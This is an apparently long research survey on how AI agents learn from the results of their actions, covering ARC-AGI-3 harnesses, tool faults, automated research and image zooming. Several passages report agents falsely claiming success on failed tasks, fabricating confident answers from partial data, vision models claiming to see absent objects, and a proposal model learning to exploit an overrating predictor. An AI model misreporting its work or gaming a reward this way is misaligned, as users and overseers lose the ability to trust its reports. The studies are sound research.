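On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness. When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and compacted old messages instead of deleting them, it scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games. Neither change gave the model any information about the games, so the improvement is good evidence that the model had been learning from outcomes and then losing what it had learned. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra later showed a larger effect.

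The dispute was about what a fair test should include. ARC Prize wanted all models to use the same plain harness, because people can build a harness that contains much of the solution. In one of ARC Prize's own tests, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a custom harness and 97.1% with one, but on another game it scored 0% either way. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet replied to OpenAI that harnesses made for the benchmark were not acceptable, but general settings available to every customer were, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

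This distinction seems right for our question too. A custom harness can do the model's work for it, but an agent that forgets the previous level can't show what it learned there.

### What weaker models got wrong

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and reasoning records from two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings. Three kinds of failure recurred.

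The most common failure was to notice correctly what an action did and then draw the wrong general rule, or none. In the game cn04, Opus 4.7 found that it could rotate a shape and then place it successfully. It then wrongly assumed that whole shapes had to overlap, and mistook a change in the top row for progress. In cd82, it had found by its sixth move that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint. It never combined these actions to paint the target pattern, although it could apparently have predicted each step.

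The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, the game with the key, as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. It then used its moves to test things that would make sense in Breakout.

Sometimes a model passed a level without learning the rule. In ka59, Opus 4.7 completed level 1 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. Level 1 could be completed despite this mistake, but level 2 required matching shapes and pushing them. Opus 4.7 clicked on each target to "fill" it and never recovered. Completing one level is therefore weak evidence that a model knows what its actions do, and later levels are a better test.

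ARC Prize concludes that Opus 4.7 settled too firmly on wrong theories, whereas GPT-5.5 often had the right idea but kept considering others. In ar25, GPT-5.5 noticed that one object mirrored another, but then guessed that the game was like Tetris, Frogger or Pong. OpenAI's finding suggests another explanation, since a model that can't see its earlier reasoning has to work out the rules again every turn. The evidence about GPT-5.5 is also less direct, because its normal runs returned no reasoning and ARC Prize had to use a separate mode that asked for more explanation.

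### Astra's notes and programs

Astra's notes on the Standard harness were short and precise. In a game called s5i5, it wrote

`9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)`

which lists the places to click and what each click does. A click at (49,18), for example, rotates something. This is a small piece of a world model, because it links each action to a change. Another note from the same game, `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, is a plan. It sets out an order for changing the lengths of two coloured parts. In another game, Astra recorded its own position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing, which is a state representation.

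Opus 4.7 had found some of the same kinds of facts but failed to combine them. Astra's notes contained both what the controls do and a plan that depends on those effects, and its actions were efficient, so it probably used what it had learned to choose its moves. The Standard harness strengthens this inference, because Astra could deliberately carry forward only its notes. But ARC Prize did not edit the notes to test this. An experimenter could swap two sets of coordinates, so that the note gives the wrong place for "rotate", and see whether Astra clicks there.

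ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. In the maze game tu93, Astra started with a program for finding paths, then added programs for combat and for moving patrols, and another, `sync_state.py`, to check its predictions against what happened. Together these programs form about as explicit a world model as possible, and Astra built it from its own experience of the game. However, the predictor is a program outside the model's weights, so the result should be credited to Astra and its tools together.

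Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, report that other harnesses of this kind, developed with human guidance, reached 100% on the public games with both GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on those games has therefore been 13.3%, 38.3% or 100%, depending on the software around it.

Lehmann and Vahdati tested whether models could build and improve such a harness without human help. In each of 27 runs, a model wrote a harness, played five games with it, read the records and revised the harness twice. The researchers tested every version on 20 other games. Some harnesses scored nothing and others came close to the maximum. The average score on the other games was 24.5% before revision, and the two revisions added only 2.8 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 7.4. On the five games that supplied the feedback, they added 8.4 points. So a model may learn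 a good deal about the games it has played without learning much about how to approach new ones.

### Completing levels without a language model

A program can also complete many of these levels without learning any general rule. Rudakov and colleagues wrote one that contains no language model and needs no training. It divides each frame into patches of a single colour and ranks them by how much they look like buttons. It builds a map of every state it has visited and the actions it has tried in each. If the current state has an untried action of high enough rank, the program tries it. Otherwise, it takes the shortest known route to a state that has one.

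In an early version of the benchmark with six games and 52 levels, this program completed a median of 30 levels in eight-hour runs. With a limit of 4,000 actions per game, it completed 10 levels on the three private games, compared with 5 for an agent that used GPT-4.1 to write code and 6 for random play.

The program's map records the outcomes of actions, so in a sense the program learns from them, but the map only lists what has already happened. If the program has moved a block to the right in one place, it can't predict what the same key will do in another. The program did badly in games with many possible states, and it relies on the games being fully visible and free of chance.

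Counting an agent's actions largely distinguishes understanding from this kind of blind search, which counting completed levels can't do. The early version ranked agents by completed levels and used actions only to break ties, while the current score heavily penalises long searches. Rudakov and colleagues' program could use up to 96,000 actions per game, whereas Astra needed about half as many actions as people did. Blind search is therefore a good explanation for some of the early results, but it can't account for Astra's.

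### Guessing the rules in advance

Prior knowledge is harder to rule out. A company could train a model on millions of similar generated games, and the model would then start with many good guesses about the rules. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. In one test on those, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it.

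The Decoder raises the same possibility for Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In one puzzle built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, so it can't have learned them by acting in that puzzle. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored lower than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on games of the same type, but his tests can't show what Anthropic trained the model on.

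*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) examines how people and models learn the public games, and gives some idea of how much they guess. The researchers recorded 64 people thinking aloud in 144 completed games. They compared these recordings with public records from language models, including 119 successful runs with three harnesses that help with memory, building models and planning. They listed 354 mechanics across the 25 games, such as "clicking a green support removes it", and added code to the games to detect when each one first took effect. GPT-5.6 Sol then searched the transcripts for the moment when the player first understood each mechanic. The researchers checked 100 of these judgements by hand and agreed with 97.

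People understood 4% of the mechanics before first seeing them in action, and models with harnesses understood 7% to 11%. The models recognised roughly nine in ten mechanics only when these took effect or later, so on these games learning from outcomes was far more common than guessing in advance. However, a model with experience of similar games might need to see an effect only once to identify the rule, and this measure would count that as learning.

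Models with harnesses also recognised mechanics sooner after they first took effect, taking 24.4 actions on average compared with 90.8 for people. Some of this difference may arise because people don't say everything they understand, while models write a great deal down. People were also instructed to prioritise explaining their thoughts over finishing quickly.

Of the actions people took to gather information, 40.6% tried something unfamiliar with no theory about it, compared with 10.7% for models. About half of each group's information-gathering actions tested a specific idea. People were also more likely to settle for a rough account. In the game tu93, one person said only that an enemy followed the player's path, and planned to lead it on a detour. A model playing the same game recorded five positions on an enemy's patrol and worked out that each round trip took eight moves.

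In these records, the models accepted 593 false conclusions about how the games worked and later corrected 451 of them (76%). People stated only 15 and corrected 11 (73%). The models' record is clearly better than Opus 4.7's behaviour in ka59, but Liu and colleagues counted only successful runs, and a model that never corrects an important mistake is unlikely to succeed.

### Testing what the agent learned, apart from its score

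An agent's efficiency still doesn't show exactly what it learned. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, point out that an agent that fails at first and then succeeds may have worked out why it failed, or may just have kept trying other things. They propose changing the evidence partway through a task and checking whether the agent revises the relevant part of its plan. In s5i5, for example, the experimenter could make the "rotate" control lengthen a bar instead. After one surprising click, an agent that has learned a separate rule for each control should revise only its plans for that control.

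*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutumnBench, a benchmark of 43 small grid worlds that separates learning from scoring. The agent first explores a world for as long as it chooses, with no goal or reward, and can reset it at any time to try different actions from the same starting state. It is then tested in a changed version of that world, much as Tolman's rats found food in a maze they had already explored.

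Suppose that clicking on a cell releases a drop of water, which falls until it lands on something. Each world comes with three kinds of test, 129 in all:

- Prediction: part of the final picture is hidden, and the agent has to fill it in, for instance by working out where the drop has landed.
- Detecting a change: at some point the rules change, perhaps so that drops fall through solid blocks. The agent has to report the first step at which what it sees departs from what the old rules would produce.
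- Planning: the agent receives a target picture and has to find actions that produce it.

The three tests require the agent to use the same knowledge in different ways. Detecting a change is especially relevant to perception, because the agent has to compare each observation with what it expected. The agent knows in advance which kind of test is coming, so its exploration has some purpose.

Warrier and colleagues found that 517 people did much better than five leading models, which they attribute to differences in how people and models explored and updated their beliefs. The gap may well have narrowed since 2025, given how far scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen. But some of the worlds in the study have hidden states and chance events, which ARC-AGI-3 mostly lacks, so they might be difficult even for a model that plays ARC-AGI-3 almost perfectly.

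## Tool use and long work by software agents

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, but most software tools have names and manuals that describe what they do. An agent can use these tools well without first learning their effects by acting. It still has to notice when a tool fails or changes, and researchers test this by altering what the tool returns.

### From Toolformer to reinforcement learning

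Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, taught a model to use tools with a rule that compares outcomes. They took GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and had it suggest places in ordinary web text where a call to a calculator, a search engine or another tool might help. They ran each call and kept it only if its result made the following text easier to predict:

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

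L⁺ is the prediction loss on the following text given the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of two losses, one with no call and one with the call but no result, and τ is a threshold. The loss covers five tokens, and the nearest one gets a third of the total weight.

In one example, a text states that 400 of 1,400 participants (29%) passed a test. The call `Calculator(400 / 1400)` returns 0.29. Suppose the model gives "29" a probability of 0.05 with no call, 0.08 with the call alone and 0.80 with the result. If nothing else changes, adding the result lowers the loss by log(0.80/0.08)/3, or about 0.77, so the call passes a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 1.0.

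Comparing the call and its result with the call alone ensures that the result itself helps, and not just the hint that a number is coming. This resembles a contingency test, but the researchers' filter makes the comparison, and the model then imitates the calls that pass. The filter doesn't require the model to predict what a call will return.

Toolformer scored 5.2 to 18.6 points higher than the best version of GPT-J without tools on three sets of factual statements to complete. It used a question-answering tool 98.1% of the time, but the settings made calls more likely by starting one whenever the token that marks a call was among the ten most likely.

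Developers now also train tool use by reinforcement learning, which *Agentic Large Language Models* describes as using feedback on an agent's actions to change its policy. Typically, the model attempts a task several times, the harness runs its tool calls, and a program scores the final outcome, for example by running tests. Unlike Toolformer's rule, this method scores the whole attempt, so a useless call in a successful attempt can also become more likely. If the tools never change during training, an agent is not penalized for failing to check them.

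### Results that are wrong, missing or late

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, interfered with a tool once in each of 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or controlling a vehicle. In some runs the tool returned an explicit error because it had timed out, it had disappeared or one of its parameters had been renamed. In others it returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. The six models tested were ordinary and reasoning versions from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families, and none was a leading model in late 2026.

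The agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a wrong value as one in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked. An agent can read an error message without expecting anything, but to catch a wrong value it has to compare the value with something, such as the size of the fuel tank. The agents did this fairly often, but in about four trials in ten they carried on as if the value were right.

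Agents changed their next call after a fault in 66% to 93% of trials, depending on the model. This is weak evidence that they revised their expectations, because repeating the same call was often the right response to a timeout. The reasoning versions noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts but changed their next call 10.4 points more often, and recovered about equally often. Kraishan also told two Claude models to check after each call whether the result was what they expected, but this made no clear difference to how many faults they noticed.

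Kraishan judged whether an agent had noticed a fault by what it wrote, so an agent that noticed but didn't mention it would count as having missed it. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) also looked at behaviour. Its agents often made more tool calls when a search engine, another model or a code executor returned corrupted content. They may have suspected a fault, but the corrupted content could also have left them with more work to do.

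Partial data seems especially likely to mislead agents. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four agents 2,100 times with faults in files, databases and web requests. The agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs and confidently gave a wrong answer in 6% to 26%. Partial data produced such answers in up to 38% of runs, while the agents tended to admit failure after a flat refusal. A monitor that checked claims against the tools' outputs and told the agent what to correct raised recovery from 45.6% to 56.3% and reduced wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8%.

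Late or lost replies are harder to interpret. If a payment goes through but the confirmation never arrives, an agent that tries again pays twice, so it should first check whether the payment exists. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that common benchmarks such as ToolBench and AgentBench assume each reply accurately reflects what happened, so a good score on them doesn't show that an agent would make this check.

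### Tools that change after the agent has learned them

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) changed a tool between two tasks without telling the agent. In one case, the agent schedules a meeting and puts the participants in a field called `attendees`. The calendar then renames the field `guests`, and the tool's description shows the new name. On the next task, the agent writes `attendees` again. The calendar accepts the call but ignores the unknown field, so it saves a meeting with no participants. The agent tells the user that it has scheduled the meeting.

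The researchers compared agents with experience from the current version, agents with experience from the other version, and agents with no experience. The table gives average success rates for six models.

| Documentation | No experience | Current experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88% to 100% | 100% | 26% to 49% |
| Leaves out what a number means | 63% | 100% | 23% |

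Experience made agents check less. When only the documentation listed the fields, every inexperienced agent searched it before acting, but at most 6% of experienced agents did, whether or not their experience was still valid. One model noticed that a field was no longer in the description and used it anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before." After the tool changed, the success rate was 46% for agents with one earlier task, 33% for those with three and 26% for those with ten. This resembles the effect of long practice on rats' lever presses, though the cause may be quite different.

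The perfect scores with current experience are not strong evidence of learning from outcomes. When the documentation was incomplete, the user's earlier request had explained what the numbers meant, so the agent only had to remember that explanation.

Meaningful tool names also help agents. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) removed this help by giving 28 tools names such as `fn_x9` and hiding what their inputs and outputs meant. An agent had to find out by trial what each tool did while completing five tasks in a row. Averaged over 15 models, agents completed all five tasks in 93% of runs with normal names and 32% with scrambled ones. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed every scrambled run, while GPT-5.4 completed 10% and tended to give up early. The three successful models must have learned which tool did what from the results of their own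 calls, though they already knew what it means to read a file or test a network connection.

In a harder version, seven of the 28 tool names swapped functions before each new task. If the name that used to read files now tests a connection, the agent could next try the old name of the connection test, which must now do something else, and continue this way until it finds the file reader. This takes at most six extra calls if the agent knew all the tools beforehand, while a blind search takes 14 on average.

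Claude Sonnet 5 still completed every run and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 90%, so they did revise their expectations. But Sonnet 5 also called outdated names 2.3 times per task, and Gemini's successful runs took 152 actions instead of 81. The models had not learned every tool before the first swap, so some of those extra actions would have been necessary anyway. Toh and colleagues found that more reasoning mostly made the searches longer and didn't lead the models to follow the chain.

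An agent can also cope with change without working out what changed. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents three interchangeable groups of tools, only one of which worked reliably at any time. The reliable group changed without warning during a 90-turn session but stayed the same in control sessions. After a change to a group that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 completed 87% of its turns. However, it usually called several groups at once, including in the control sessions.

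Ye then told the agents to reuse whatever had just worked and to switch after a failure. Ye measured accuracy by multiplying the shares of calls that went to the reliable group after each change, so a 50% share after each of two changes gives 0.25. With the instruction, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.86, while two of the other three models barely improved. GPT-5.5 could evidently use the feedback to choose its next call, but the prompt contained the rule for doing so.

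### True and misleading feedback

Code repair is a good way to compare the effects of accurate feedback, misleading feedback and no feedback. Suppose a library update renames a function and breaks a program. One agent can run tests against the new version, another gets no test results, and a third gets results from the old version, where the broken program still passes. An agent that uses feedback should do best with results from the new version and may stop too early with results from the old one. All three agents should be allowed the same number of attempts, because otherwise the tests might help only by giving an agent more chances.

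*Accepted but Wrong* (2026) uses a related design in which the library changes, the program's required behaviour stays the same, and the researchers vary the check that decides whether a repair is ready for release. The danger is that a repair can pass the check and still be wrong. The paper cites work by Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, who found that tools written by agents did worse on requirements held back for later than on the checks the agents ran while working.

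Xu and colleagues tested better feedback for tool calls instead of code. Their services normally returned the same acknowledgement for a correct call and an outdated one. When the services returned what they had saved, success after a change rose from 45% to 79%. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a record showing the mistake but did nothing about it.

Agents that chose to look up the saved result were much better at using it. In 94 of the 97 runs in which an agent made an outdated call and then looked up the result, the agent corrected the call. Some of this difference may be because agents that look are already paying more attention. The researchers also tried adding an instruction to the user's request.

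| Added to the request | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% |
| Read the documentation first | 99% | 25% |
| Look up the result and correct any mistake | 91% | 69% |

Agents told to look up the result still made the outdated call first. They changed their next call after seeing the true outcome, but they hadn't predicted that the outdated one would fail. Announcing that the service had been updated raised success only from 46% to 50%.

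### Forecasts and reports of success

An agent that knows what its actions will do should also have some idea of whether it will succeed. An experimenter can test this by asking the agent for its probability of success before its first tool call. The forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, the agent completes about 80% of the tasks it gives an 80% chance. After a failure, it should lower its forecast for similar tasks.

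A report made after the task is a weaker test, because by then the agent could have checked. Xu and colleagues found that agents reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation and in 92% of failed runs with incomplete documentation. In the second case, if the agents also reported success whenever they succeeded, only about a quarter of their claims were true:

0.23 / (0.23 + 0.77 × 0.92) ≈ 0.25

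Every such claim would have been true with current experience. A user who reads only the agent's final message can't tell the two situations apart.

### Predicting the results of AI experiments

In automated research, a forecast comes before an expensive action. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, trained a model to propose changes to how other language models are built and trained. Testing a proposal means training a model, which can take 45 hours on a modern chip. Reinforcement learning on 25,600 proposals would take over a million chip-hours, so their method, LM2LM, uses predicted results as the reward:

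1. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reads the records of 100 real experiments and predicts how much each new proposal will lower the target model's loss.
2. Qwen3.8-27B writes eight proposals for each situation, and training favours those with the best predicted results.
3. Three times during training, the researchers run some of the highest-rated proposals and add the real results to the records, about 100 in all.

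GPT-6 Sol's weights stay fixed, so it learns from the experiments only in context. Given two proposals for the same situation, it picked the better one 61% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers left the records unchanged, its accuracy fell from 72% to 37% as training went on. The Qwen model had learned to write the kinds of proposals that GPT-6 Sol overrated.

GPT-6 Sol predicted that changing the optimiser of a small model called NanoChat would produce a gain of 0.7 to 1.25, on a scale that makes different tasks comparable, but the real result was a loss of 1.46. The share of the Qwen model's NanoChat proposals that made this change rose from 30% to 79% with unchanged records, but fell to 8% with the real result added. This is good evidence that predictions shaped what the Qwen model learned to propose, and that real outcomes corrected them.

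The next table shows results from real training runs on new tasks with standard language models. Gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte of text.

| Model writing the proposals | Average gain | Proposals that made things worse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.9 | 70% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with 300 records in its prompt | 4.0 | 41% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 records in its prompt | 6.2 | 30% |
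| Qwen3.8-27B trained with LM2LM | 17.1 | 39% |

The trained model's average gain was nearly three times that of GPT-6 Sol with records, but it did better in only 51.7% of the 60 situations. Its advantage came from larger gains rather than more frequent wins. Training with 200 fixed records gave an average gain of 14.8, so updating the records during training accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

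As in Gao and colleagues' method, the trained model works without the separate predictor, so the model may not be predicting results itself.

### Logs from deployed agents

Logs of real work contain much longer and more varied sessions than these experiments, and the feedback comes from real software. But a log records only the call the agent made and the reply it got, so it can't show what would have happened if either had been different. The sessions are also a selected sample, because people give agents jobs they expect them to manage and may stop a session that is going badly. And the tools are mostly familiar, such as `git` and `pip`, whose effects the training text describes at length. Toh and colleagues' results suggest how much this familiarity can matter.

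Even the record of what an agent did can mislead. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 47,828 commands from real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* The software between the model and the computer altered 12.0% of the commands that contained code, special characters or long text. When it altered backslashes, the wrong action ran without any error in 80.7% of cases. An evaluator who saw only the logs would blame the model for 95.1% of the failures, although this software caused more than half of them. When the software alters a command, the agent sees the result of the altered version and could draw the wrong lesson about the one it wrote.

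## Using action to perceive

Some actions, such as listing the files in a folder, change only what the agent sees next. A model may take such an action to see better, and its expectation of what the action will reveal may also change how it reads the result. These abilities are separate, because a model could zoom in on every picture out of habit and then read each close-up without regard to what it had asked for.

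Pictures are a good place to test both, because zooming in changes the view without changing the picture.

### Looking closer at a picture

In April 2025 OpenAI introduced models that crop, zoom and rotate images while they reason, which it called "thinking with images". *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning*, a 2025 survey, distinguishes these operations from tools that turn a picture into text, such as image captioners. It classes cropping and zooming as exploration, because they reveal details that a single view of the whole picture might miss.

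A crop can reveal more because a model takes in only a limited amount of detail per image. Suppose the limit is 1,000 × 1,000 pixels and a street photo measures 4,000 × 4,000. The software shrinks the photo to a quarter of its width, so a shop sign 80 pixels wide becomes 20 pixels wide. If the model crops the original photo to the 1,000 × 1,000 region around the sign, the sign stays 80 pixels wide and may become readable.

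The request is an ordinary tool call. In an example from *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model calls `image_zoom_in_tool` with the box `[50, 100, 200, 300]`, which gives the left, top, right and bottom edges. The harness crops the image to that box, enlarges the crop and adds it to the model's context. The model can then answer or ask for another box.

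Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, trained a model to do this by reinforcement learning, without showing it any examples of good zooming. They started from Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, and used this reward:

reward = accuracy + format + bonus, where the model gets the bonus only if it zoomed at least once and answered correctly

The bonus was necessary, because the model soon stopped zooming without it. Training with the bonus went through three stages. In the first 20 steps, the model zoomed more and more but chose its boxes badly. From step 20 to step 45, it zoomed very often, and its boxes overlapped better with the regions that held the answers. From step 45 to step 80, it zoomed less often but stayed as accurate. Zheng and colleagues conclude that it had learned to zoom only when it needed to.

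On V*, a set of questions about small objects in large photos, DeepEyes's accuracy rose from 71.2% to 90.1%. But a copy of the model that trained on the same questions without zooming reached 88.5%, so most of the improvement didn't require the zoom. On HR-Bench 8K, which uses even larger images, the copy without zooming fell from 65.3% to 60.8%, while DeepEyes rose to 72.6%. Zheng and colleagues take this as proof that zooming in is essential for seeing fine detail.

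### Taking the zoom away

Later studies tested that conclusion by removing the zoom from models that had already learned to use it. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) also ran each model with every crop replaced by one of the same shape from elsewhere in the picture. The table gives accuracy on V* for five of their models.

| Model | With zoom | Without zoom | With random crops |
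|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Thyme | 83.2% | 80.2% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4% | 82.0% | 38.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8% | 82.3% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 84.2% | 30.4% |

DeepEyes did equally well with the right crops, the wrong crops and no crops. On HR-Bench 8K it scored 72.0% with the zoom and 72.6% without, so the finished model didn't need to zoom in even on that benchmark. Training with crops may have improved how well it sees without them, or the copy trained without crops may have trained badly.

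Other models did benefit from zooming, especially on hard pictures. On VisualProbe, which also tests fine detail, Mini-o3 scored 55.0% with the zoom and 33.7% without it. Its accuracy collapsed with random crops partly because, in 84.8% of the V* runs, it kept making new crops until it reached the limit on calls. Wang and colleagues also ran a version that forced the model to answer at the limit. Accuracy remained well below normal, so running out of calls doesn't explain the whole drop.

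Training may improve a model's sight more than its use of the zoom. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two models at 21 points each over the course of training, with and without the zoom. They attribute over 70% of the change to improvement that also appeared without the zoom. When tested without the zoom, copies trained without it were about as accurate as copies trained with it (64.4% against 63.6% for Qwen2.5-VL, and 67.8% against 68.1% for Qwen3-VL).

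Zooming could still help. Before this training, Qwen3-VL already averaged 61.2% with the zoom and 53.0% without it, because its developers had taught it to crop. Ma and colleagues also collected 187 questions that this model answered correctly only after zooming. In 93% of them, human reviewers and another AI model agreed that the crop had helped in a way a person would recognise. For Qwen2.5-VL, which had no earlier practice at cropping, the figure was 63%.

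### When a look is worth taking

A model that looks in order to learn something should look when it expects the view to help:

value of a look = expected chance of a correct answer after looking − chance of a correct answer now

If a model thinks a scarf is equally likely to be red or blue, and a close-up would show which, looking raises its chance of being right from 0.5 to 1.0, so the look is worth 0.5. If its chance of being right is already 0.98, no view can be worth more than 0.02.

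Wang and colleagues estimated how close models come to this standard. Just before each zoom, they measured the probability the model gave to the correct option minus the probability it gave to the most likely wrong one. In 64% of Qwen3-VL-8B's zooms, this gap already exceeded 0.95, so zooming could hardly help. In the remaining cases, zooming was very useful. The model seems able to get information by zooming, but it often zooms when it doesn't need to.

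They also separated the value of the picture from the effect of merely asking for it. Suppose the gap is 0.2 before a zoom, 0.8 after the real crop and 0.5 after a random one. The gap has risen by 0.6, but half of that rise would have happened whatever the crop contained. Only the other 0.3 comes from what the model saw:

visual evidence gain = gap after the real crop − gap after a random crop

| Model | Average rise with the real crop | With a random crop | Visual evidence gain |
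|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 |

This is a contingency measure like the one for the button and the light, with a random crop in place of "no press". For DeepEyes, an irrelevant crop produced nearly all of the rise, possibly because the model had nearly always answered after a crop in training and so was readier to commit to an answer after any crop.

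DeepEyes's reward encourages zooming on every question, because a correct answer earns more after a zoom than without one, even if the zoom added nothing. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepEyes zoomed on practically every question in its tests, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model had learned to look selectively. Pixel Reasoner, another model that learned to zoom by reinforcement learning, zoomed on 76% of V* questions and 41% of HR-Bench 8K questions. Zooming raised its accuracy on V* from 79.9% to 82.5% but lowered it on HR-Bench 8K from 66.5% to 65.4%.

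Models also fail to look when they should. Ma and colleagues examined questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong before and after training, with and without the zoom. In a sample of 100 where the model hadn't zoomed, they judged that it should have in 82. In the 99 where it had zoomed, it chose the wrong region in 52. In another 37 it answered wrongly even though the crop contained the answer, and in the last 10 the detail was too small or unclear even when enlarged.

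### Seeing what one expected to see

Those 37 errors raise the question of how a model reads a view it has asked for. Zhao and colleagues let models choose their first crop on V*, then secretly replaced it with one that either showed the object in question or didn't. They then checked whether the model's next reasoning step claimed to see the object.

| Model | Claims to see the object in a random crop without it | Claims to see it in a black image | Denies seeing it when it is there |
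|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 98.0% | 1.6% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 56.9% | 95.1% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| FaithTwI | 2.2% | 0.0% | 8.7% |

In one example, DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner reported seeing the target in a random crop and in a solid black image. CodeV, whose training rewarded it for zooming in on the right place, zoomed in correctly but then reported that the target was not there. All three still gave the correct answer, Mickey Mouse.

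Expectation ought to influence perception to some extent. In the earlier formula for state estimation, an agent weights what it expects after its action by how well the observation fits. DeepEyes behaves as if every observation fitted equally well. It may expect to find the object and let that expectation override the image, or it may have learned to write "I can see it" after any crop, which requires no expectation. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but CodeV's habit of denying that it sees things that are in the image suggests that fixed phrases play some part.

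Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training and tested the model along the way. It claimed to see absent objects in 51.7% of cases at the start and 100% by the end. Over the same period, its accuracy on V* without zooming rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the two changes are connected, because a model that can answer from the whole picture earns the reward whether or not it reads the crop. So DeepEyes could get better at choosing where to look, as Zheng and colleagues found, while its reports of what it saw there got worse.

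They tried to fix this with FaithTwI. During training, they kept a question only if supplying the right crop made the current model noticeably more accurate, which is close to the value of a look as defined above. Fewer than a quarter of the questions they checked passed. They also rewarded the model for answering without a zoom when it could. Zooming helped the finished model, which scored 77.3% on HR-Bench 8K with the zoom and 71.5% without it.

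The model's accuracy in judging the crops probably comes mostly from a simpler source, the roughly 1,000 worked examples it imitated before reinforcement learning. Some of these showed a zoom missing its target and the model noticing. Without the examples, the model claimed to see absent objects in 96.3% of cases. With them but without the selected questions or the extra reward, it judged 91.9% of crops correctly, compared with 94.5% for the full method.

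Some models do compare the image they receive with the one they requested. When Wang and colleagues supplied random crops, Mini-o3 and the two Qwen3-VL models often wrote that the crop didn't match what they had asked for, and tried again. This is the best evidence in these studies that a model's own action affects how it interprets the next input, because a picture of a hedge is a mismatch only if the model asked for something else, such as a sign. The evidence would be stronger if the experimenters had also kept the crop fixed and changed the request, as in the empty-folder test proposed earlier.

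### Words the model did not choose

A model also takes in everything it has written as input. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) to test whether Claude could recognise words it hadn't chosen. In one test, Claude read a sentence about a crooked painting and had to reply with the first word that came to mind. Lindsey inserted "bread" as Claude's reply, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually said the word was an accident.

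In other trials, Lindsey added a direction representing the concept of bread to Claude's activations from before the reply, as in the steering experiments described earlier. Claude then tended to accept the word as its own, and sometimes invented a reason for it. The text was the same in both conditions, so Claude's judgement depended partly on its earlier internal activity and not only on how odd the word was.

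The model seems to check a word in the text against traces of what it was about to write. If the two match, it treats the word as its own. This resembles the brain's use of an efference copy.

This is only partly like an efference copy, which is used to predict how a movement will change what the senses receive. Here the output and the input are the same word, so there is almost nothing to predict. Planting "bread" may also have made the word seem relevant to the conversation without affecting any record of an intention. The model's access to its own states is unreliable too. In a companion experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named a planted concept only about 20% of the time, even with the best settings.

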